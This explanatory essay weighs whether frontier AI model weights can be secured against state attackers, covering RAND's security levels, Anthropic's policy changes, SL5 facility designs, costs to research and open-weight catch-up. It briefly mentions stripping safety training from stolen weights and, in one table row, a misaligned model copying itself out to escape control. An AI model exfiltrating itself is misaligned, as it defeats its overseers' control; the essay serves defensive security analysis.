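# Whether securing frontier AI model weights is feasible and worthwhile

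## Model weights, the states that might steal them, and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model such as GPT-4 or Claude combines a fixed design, called the architecture, with a very long list of these numbers, which encode nearly everything the model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access to the models. Customers send text and get text back, but never receive the weights. Since at least 2022, people who work on AI risk have worried that a foreign intelligence service will steal the weights. They disagree about whether a company can stop the most capable states from doing so, and about whether stopping them would change much.

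Both sides take their terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report focuses on the theft or copying of the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the engineering know-how. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids all of that. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. That computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. But a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once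 would need a great many AI chips, so stolen weights are worth most to a state that already has them.

A thief who steals a model's weights does not get most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these are classifiers, separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones, and a thief running the model on private machines has no reason to install them. For example, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers.

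Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can remove that training cheaply. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was a weak model by today's standards, but anyone who holds the weights of a stronger model can also continue training it.

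A developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had obtained a key to its models and used the models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights, canceling a key would not have stopped them from using the models. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leak irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time.

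Weights are far from the only secret an AI company has. RAND singled them out partly because they concentrate so much value and partly because it thinks a company has a better chance of guarding them than of guarding anything else:

- The files are huge. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice and to slow down. Suppose a company caps the traffic leaving its weight servers at one megabyte per second: a two-terabyte file would then need about 23 days to get out.
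- Hardly anyone needs to read them. Customers need answers from the model, and most staff need to run it or adjust it. A company can give them a narrow software interface that does those jobs and offers no way to copy the file.

A model's architecture is harder to protect than its weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. Companies often get training data from public sources or commercial sellers, so they don't have exclusive control of it.

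The same reasoning applies with more force to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to these insights and points out that some of the most valuable could leak in an overheard phone call. It also distinguishes the two kinds of theft. Stolen weights give the thief a working model with no further research, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Algorithmic insights would therefore still be worth stealing even if weights were perfectly secure.

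### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defense

RAND's team interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31): 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, along with six government national-security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and from published cases it drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. The list falls into nine categories:

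- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the primary security system
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers recruiting or pressuring people

The team listed an attack vector if they found evidence of its real use, if a majority of the commenting experts called it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that have never become public.

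RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity," OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts rated how feasible each attack vector would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. RAND used these scores to assign protections to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A protection against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 for that vector. RAND adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation, mainly to add overlapping defenses in case one fails.

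| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one employee with sensitive access | Months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | SL3 |
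| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The dispute is mostly about the last row, OC5, which covers the few operations that the world's most capable states rank highest. RAND defines an OC5 operation as roughly comparable to, or less capable than, 1,000 people working for years with a total budget of up to $1 billion for that operation alone. Their expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art in fields that include cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, and state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

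The same country can be both an OC4 and an OC5 attacker. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that OC5 operations are rare even for them. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would have used more than a quarter of that. Whether a developer faces an OC5 attacker therefore depends more on how much one of its adversaries wants the weights than on who those adversaries are.

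A company at SL3 can probably hold off a professional criminal gang, a firm of industrial spies or a disgruntled employee. At SL4 it can probably hold off a foreign intelligence service that treats it as one target among a hundred. SL5 is meant for a company that is a top priority for such a service. RAND says a system at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, but makes the weaker claim that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of this kind. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights that are not in production use are kept on a network with no connection to any other.

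These categories rest on carefully collected expert judgment, as RAND acknowledges. It describes its scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The interviewees largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states, where most of the evidence is secret. The national-security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND reasonably infers that its scores may well be too low, but the same secrecy would make it hard for anyone to show that they were too high. RAND offers the levels as a rough calibration tool, not a standard that a company could be certified against, so placing a laboratory "at SL3" is an estimate.

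### Where the companies stand

In February 2024, Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, and expected that a state had already stolen weights from one of them. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on parts of SL4 and some others far behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within a few years. Both speakers were arguing for more security, and neither could point to a published audit. Their estimates were informed and roughly consistent with each other, but they are now out of date.

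Company policies provide firmer evidence, though they describe goals more than results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were. OpenAI's framework listed security practices without naming the attackers they were meant to stop. Anthropic was more specific, which made its policy easier to criticize.

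Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ties its precautions to what its models can do. Its ASL-3 tier included a security standard for weights, and the company announced in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* in May 2025 that the tier was in force. Eight days earlier, it had changed what the standard covered. Anthropic (2026) describes the change in its public log as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, in effect employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders," a term that included staff who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

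Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, immediately objected that Anthropic had not explained what counts as such a system, and that on a natural reading the exception might cover a large share of its technical staff. Outsiders commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so Greenblatt doubted that a company open to theft by many of its employees could be "highly protected" against criminal gangs, which Anthropic still said the standard would stop. The timing also suggested that Anthropic might have been unable to meet the old wording. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers that trigger ASL-3, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, do not come mainly from stolen weights. Greenblatt replied that a thief might steal the model for another purpose and then let it spread, and that a model able to speed up AI research would be dangerous if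 less careful people had it.

Greenblatt conceded that Anthropic might have stayed in compliance throughout, thought the lapse was tolerable for the models of the day, and considered most other companies' policies worse. But RAND's framework supports the central point. RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in one class and notes that protection against employees also protects against intruders who pose as them. A standard that excludes the insiders with the best access falls short of SL3 as RAND defines it, however well it protects against everyone else.

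Anthropic's 2026 statements show more effort on security but much the same boundary. The company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company kept the ASL-3 protections and recommended that the whole industry aim for SL4 and defend against insiders up to and including the chief executive. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that Anthropic began in April. The company had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its own exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

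In August, Anthropic published the Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of its own models. According to the August commentary, the report's appendix on weight security lists ten controls and names cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that the ASL-3 protections are built to stop. Sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws remain out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers. It cannot inspect its rivals' systems, so its claim about them is an informed opinion. Its admission about itself is more credible, since a company has little to gain by understating its own security.

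Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to secure, for three reasons. New data centers come online with uneven security, and models improve faster than defenses do. Theft also becomes relatively more attractive as developers vet customers more strictly and make it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs.

The best public evidence suggests that a leading developer in 2026 aims for something close to SL3, except against the best-placed insiders, and does not claim SL4. RAND judged SL5, two levels above SL3, "currently not possible" in 2024, and its experts disagreed about what it would take. It is still unclear whether anyone can reach SL5, and how much doing so would hinder the research that makes the weights worth stealing. A separate question is whether reaching it would matter, because other developers publish the weights of capable models, and some train their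 own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

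## Whether the highest level can be reached, and what it costs research

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." It reasoned that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that several measures on its SL5 list still had to be developed. RAND left out measures that required novel research or might not work at all. It expected some of the remaining work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community. The judgment was based on the tools available in mid-2024 and could change if engineers build better ones.

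RAND's experts disagreed about how much security is needed and whether any would be enough, as well as about timing. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, including states, which would mean the leading developers are already close to adequate protection. At the other, some thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. In that case, a company that pays for SL5 would get little protection from the OC5 attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

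The experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about whether to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They largely agreed that confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but was not ready for production in 2024.

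### Holding a file that is in use

Ryan Greenblatt and jbash argued this point more sharply online. Greenblatt wanted SL5 in place by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. Jbash, a pseudonymous commenter who once worked in what jbash calls the formal security world, replied that no security is fully proof against state attackers.

Greenblatt set the goal for SL5 at an 80 to 90% chance of preventing theft over two years if China made stealing the weights one of its three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. This is much weaker than "state-proof" suggests, since it leaves a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years, or 19 to 36% over four years if the risk stayed constant. Greenblatt also expected that a company might soon need something stronger than SL5, because a state might mount an attack of unprecedented size.

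Jbash thought even this target was out of reach, both technically and because of how companies behave. A file in use has to sit on running machines that people maintain, and jbash did not think anyone could protect such a file from that kind of effort for two years. Jbash added that RAND's list left out a whole set of standard spying techniques. In jbash's experience, clients often rejected the only measure that would give them the assurance they wanted, then installed an inadequate substitute and called it equivalent. Jbash expected AI companies to do the same with RAND's isolation and supply chain requirements, and preferred to prepare for the aftermath of a theft.

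The technical disagreement is hard to settle from outside. Greenblatt uses percentages to define a target and guesses that RAND's measures would meet it, while RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations. Jbash's pessimism rests on experience that nobody else can check. The prediction about companies is easier to test, and the events of 2026 mostly support it.

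### Protecting less, and sharing the bill

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls someone a "security doomer" if they think that AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage accepts much of their argument. No leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved one company's research speed, or drove its researchers to a rival, would be untenable for that company.

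Brundage argues that a company should stop trying to guard most of its algorithmic insights this strictly and concentrate on weights, which are large and which almost nobody needs to read directly. It should apply the strictest measures only to the models that warrant them. Brundage also proposes that governments, philanthropists and rival companies share the cost of the tools, particularly confidential computing that works for full-size models, and published designs for secure software interfaces. Brundage adds that nobody knows how cheap weight security could become, because so few people have tried to reduce its cost.

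Brundage cites nuclear weapons as evidence that strong security is possible. No terrorist has stolen one and used it on a city, even though the weapons have to be ready for use at short notice. But a thief can copy model weights without removing the original, which makes them more like the design of the bomb than a warhead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed that design to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project.

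Brundage's other comparison, with root cryptographic keys, is better. These are the secret numbers at the top of the system that lets a web browser check that a site is genuine. Like model weights, a root key is information in use, and a thief could do billions of dollars of damage with it. Yet the companies that hold root keys routinely keep them safe by sealing each key in a small device that can sign data with it but does not release it. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models.

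But signing is one simple operation, and its software rarely changes. A frontier model runs on thousands of chips, using software that engineers constantly revise. An intruder can also use a key without removing it from its sealed device. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar got its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates. The comparison therefore supports Brundage's argument much more strongly for a finished model behind a narrow interface than for a model that researchers are still changing.

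### What a cap on outgoing data can do

Weights have one advantage over keys, which is that a key can leak in an instant and a terabyte cannot. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this helps. Take a file of one terabyte, roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each:

- If hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the file needs about 12 days to leave, even if the thief controls the whole connection.
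- At 100 kilobytes per second it needs about 116 days.
- A public service that sends its customers a million tokens per second puts out about 4 megabytes per second. It passes a terabyte of ordinary answers in under three days.

A company cannot cap the traffic of a mass service below what its customers use, so it would have to rely on detecting stolen weights hidden among the model's answers. A thief who managed to hide them in a tenth of the traffic would have a
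complete copy in about a month.

For internal use, however, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would allow 25,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each, which is more than 4,000 people could read without pausing. A laboratory whose researchers mainly read results could work within that limit. The cap would be much more restrictive if thousands of AI agents inside were writing code to run on machines outside. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, so the cap has to leave a wide margin.

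The cap also needs other defenses alongside it. It slows the transfer, which helps only if someone notices the theft before the transfer finishes, and it does not stop a person from carrying out a disk.

### The designs of 2026

Two designs published in 2026 move the discussion from whether SL5 is possible to what an SL5 facility would look like. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, dated March. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

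It starts with an air gap, meaning that the network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models has no connection to any outside network. Every system that touches the weights sits in a "weight enclave," a smaller isolated zone within that network. Each enclave is in a single building, a hardware cap limits how much data can leave it, and its chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The rooms have no wireless devices and generally no windows, and shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that spies can use to reconstruct what a computer is doing.

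This design gives up serving the public from the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly consider a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model may be worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. A bandwidth cap also makes most sense in this case, provided the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. To keep the output small, they suggest summarizing results inside the enclave, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

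They are open about what they have not solved:

- They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.
- They do not know whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. They call current defenses insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.
- They do not know whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can resist a state.
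- They have not chosen a number for the bandwidth cap.
- They are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Designers have to build the security features into the silicon before manufacture, and the makers of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

The draft's acknowledgments name security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the draft says this does not imply endorsement. Neither company has publicly committed to building what the draft proposes. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put a talk about the proposal on a workshop agenda.

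RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) reaches a more confident conclusion about a narrower task, securing inference, which means running a model that has already finished training. RAND says developers could build a dedicated SL5 inference facility today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proof to check that the critical components do exactly what their specifications require.

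That is a change from 2024, when RAND thought that running production models at SL5 needed more research. But the design has severe restrictions, including fixed software, limited connectivity and access for only a few people, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence rests on engineering analysis rather than a working facility that has survived an attack. A data center with fixed software also cannot host a research laboratory's daily experiments.

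AI models that can find and exploit software flaws make attacks less work, so an attacker can try many more ways in. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws first. This should help them most in small, stable systems like those RAND describes, and least in a large research network that changes every day.

### What the measures would cost research

The costs fall mostly on the way researchers work. Brundage thinks the direct expense of staff and equipment matters less than the delay.

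| Requirement | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Fewer people can contribute to projects that need them |
| Each team knows only its own part | Fewer people look at each problem, and ideas spread more slowly |
| Deep vetting before access | New staff wait, and those with the most access accept limits on travel, outside work and later jobs |
| Only tested, signed code in the enclave | Researchers cannot write and run code interactively next to the weights |
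| One building per enclave | Training across several sites may become infeasible |
| Air gap | Outside data waits for screening, and nobody can hold a video call in the secure rooms |

The row about buildings matters because developers may want to spread a large training run over several data centers, whose chips then have to exchange updates constantly. Under the draft, couriers would carry large exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers could work around this by training separately at each site and swapping updates between sites once a day on physical disks.

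Vetting staff poses a harder dilemma. Government security clearances might be strong enough for this attacker, but the US generally gives them only to citizens, and Brundage considers requiring them unworkable because so many people critical to American AI companies are not citizens. The SL5 draft therefore uses private background checks, which a company can apply to anyone. The draft admits that these may be too weak, and that how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard is an open question.

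The draft's staffing rules also create a problem for research staff. Every terminal on the protected network sits in a secure room, and only people with the highest of five levels of vetting, the level meant for custodians of the weights, may enter unescorted. Read literally, the rules require a company either to vet ordinary researchers as strictly as custodians or to have a custodian escort them all day. That would be inconvenient with a few dozen people, but with several hundred it would change what kind of organization the laboratory is.

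Brundage worries most that secrecy could stop researchers from talking across teams. AI research depends on those conversations, and on trying things quickly, much more than maintaining a decades-old weapon does. Without them, a company could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

Outside safety researchers would lose access too. Many of them, including most academics, study a model by sending it questions, which they could not do if the model were on a network with no public entrance. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which requires the weights. The draft puts that work inside the enclaves, so a visiting academic would need either the highest vetting or a constant escort, and would have to submit every program for testing and signature. Academics could still study weaker models outside the enclaves, but their findings might not hold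 for the stronger models inside. These effects follow from the draft's rules, but no frontier laboratory has worked under such rules, so nobody has measured the slowdown, and any confident claim that it would be small or ruinous is a guess.

### Anthropic stops promising to do it alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to imply that the company would pause development if it could not implement the required protections, although a footnote let it relax them if competitors were not taking similar precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of what it will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It quoted RAND's assessment of SL5 to illustrate how hard it would be for one company to achieve the strictest protections.

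Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", even for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic still promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

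RAND's verdict supports this change less than it seems to. RAND said SL5 was impossible at the time, but the standard that Anthropic now declines to promise on its own is close to SL4. RAND did warn that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than SL3, so Anthropic may well be right that a company could not make those sacrifices alone and remain competitive, but the quotation about SL5 does not establish this.

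Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing either unilaterally because he expected competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgment because declaring a model dangerous would have triggered a pause, which put pressure on staff to conclude that it was not dangerous.

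Karnofsky works for the company that benefits from this conclusion, but the critics who replied to him mostly accept the technical part. One commenter had argued for years that Anthropic could not meet its promises about state attackers. The commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had dismissed the objection and told people that the company was on track and would pause if it failed. Other people then planned around that assurance, and some supported racing China to build powerful AI partly because they believed American companies could keep the weights secure. On this view, Anthropic was wrong to make the promise and let others rely on it.

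In the comments under the post, a reader asked whether Claude's use on classified government networks showed that strong protection was already possible. A commenter replied that those networks may be reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also keeps the same weights in many data centers connected to the internet, and could stop doing so only by shutting down its consumer product and losing nearly all its income. RAND likewise says that a thief will go for the least protected copy. So SL5 protection for one copy of a model that the company also sells to the public would achieve little unless every other copy had it too.

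Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that competition makes it hard for one company to act alone, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they argue that if no company can afford this level of security unless its rivals also pay for it, Anthropic should press governments much harder to require it of everyone, which Anthropic has done only partly. They also think the company could have promised more on its own at little cost, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its published safety goals, which include security. Karnofsky's reasons for refusing a unilateral pause do not count against either proposal.

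## Whether it is worth doing when rivals release or copy similar models

Even if a company reached SL5 and nobody ever copied its weights, a sceptic could doubt that this would change much, because rivals have other ways to get a similar model. They can download one, since Chinese and American developers publish weights that match the leaders' models of a few months earlier. They can use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes only a customer's access. They can also hire people who know how the leader built its model. On this view, a company that adopts SL5 slows its own research to protect a model that rivals will match within months anyway.

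The models of 2026 make this a serious argument. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on July 16. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the leaders.

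Open-weight models are also capable enough to do harm. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack. Securing the weights of a similar model does not take that ability away from anyone.

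Governments could try to stop the releases, but the industry mostly opposes that. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred others signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities." Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's condition may soon exclude the best ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

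### How far behind the followers are

The newest measurement of the follower lag is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score, then counts the days until the open weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

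The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model's weights are released, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day, using its own index. It found an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Its previous study, which covered 2023 to October 2025, found three months. Epoch counts an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

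Narrower tests mostly give longer lags:

- **Length of task:** Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones.
- **Hacking:** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
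- **Private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months where the questions were secret, against 4 to 6 months where they were public.

The difference between private and public test results suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests, so the headline figures probably understate the lag. Those figures also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released. A reasonable estimate of the lag behind released models is two to six months on general ability, and it may be longer for hacking.

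A Chinese intelligence service would also compare a stolen model with China's best closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale," The Next Web reported.

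Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese developers were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

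Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing several times over without closing it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Rivals can get enough data for distillation, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies are less capable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests they are tuned for, and their developers still need to train them by trial and error.

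Leaked and reconstructed methods help followers too. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But staff and ideas move both ways between leaders and followers, so Epoch AI doubts that followers gain enough of an advantage from this movement to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A company that learned a new method on the day of a release might still need three months to train a model with it.

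The evidence is patchy, by the essay's own account, and does not settle whether distillation is the main cause. But a rival can distill a model only by getting answers from it, so distillation weakens the case for guarding the weights of a model sold to the public much more than the case for guarding one that only the developer's staff can use.

### What a thief gains that a follower does not

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives an informal list of reasons someone might want a model's weights. The last column below applies the sceptic's argument to each motive to show where it works.

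| Motive | Banerjee's assessment | If open weights are a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Unlikely to pay, because the developer can serve it more cheaply | Even less attractive |
| Learn how the developer builds models | Weights reveal the architecture and little else, unless the model has absorbed company secrets | Little change |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Possible | A downloaded model may be good enough |
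| Sell the weights to another state | Some states might pay over $100 million, but the value is doubtful | Worth much less |
| Use an unreleased model to speed up AI research | Valuable if the speedup is large | Still valuable |
| Publish the weights on principle | Plausible for activists, unlikely for states | Little point after a few months |
| The model copies itself out to escape control | A misaligned model might do this | Unchanged |

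If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open weights match it six months after release, a thief who takes it on the first day gains nine months over waiting for the open weights. A thief who takes it on the day of release gains six months, and one who takes it three months later gains three. If the lag after release is only two months, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, theft on the first day gains five months and theft on the day of release gains two. The months before release therefore account for much of what a thief can gain, and for most of it when open weights catch up quickly.

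Internal models may also be worth more to a thief per month. Banerjee imagines a lagging country stealing one to get the same fivefold speedup in AI research as the model's owner. He adds that a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterward. If so, a patient state might leave today's public models alone and wait to steal a model like that.

The lag may also grow. American companies are building data centers much faster than Chinese ones, which face export controls on chips, and the leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. But justifying weight security by a growing lag means relying on a forecast, because the record so far does not show a clear widening. Epoch's average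 rose from three months to four, while yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

A very large model also takes many chips to run, whether the user downloaded it or stole it. At one byte per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 20 chips with 140 gigabytes each. Using it for research would require many copies. A small group would therefore gain less from published weights than a state with large data centers would gain from a stolen model.

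The same fact makes theft by small groups less worrying. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a discussion there that dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, which is hard to hide. Habryka was unsure how long that would stay true. Another commenter replied that getting instructions for a biological weapon would take very little computing.

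### Sabotage between equals

Thiergart gave a different reason to keep investing in security even if China catches up. Once AI models do much of the work of AI research, progress could become very fast, and two countries that are nearly level would each have a strong incentive to sabotage the other. Nobody knows how long recovery would take, but Thiergart thinks a country that lost weeks or months at the wrong moment might never catch up. An attacker could also corrupt a model or its training data so subtly that the developer wasted a lot of computing power before noticing.

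This argument does not depend on the follower lag and may be strongest when the lag is zero. But it supports only some weight security measures. Isolated networks, vetted staff and signed code help against both theft and sabotage, but a cap on outgoing data would not stop an intruder from damaging a training run. Thiergart was also describing a future incentive and cited no case of a state sabotaging an AI developer.

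### Whether security slows a race or speeds it up

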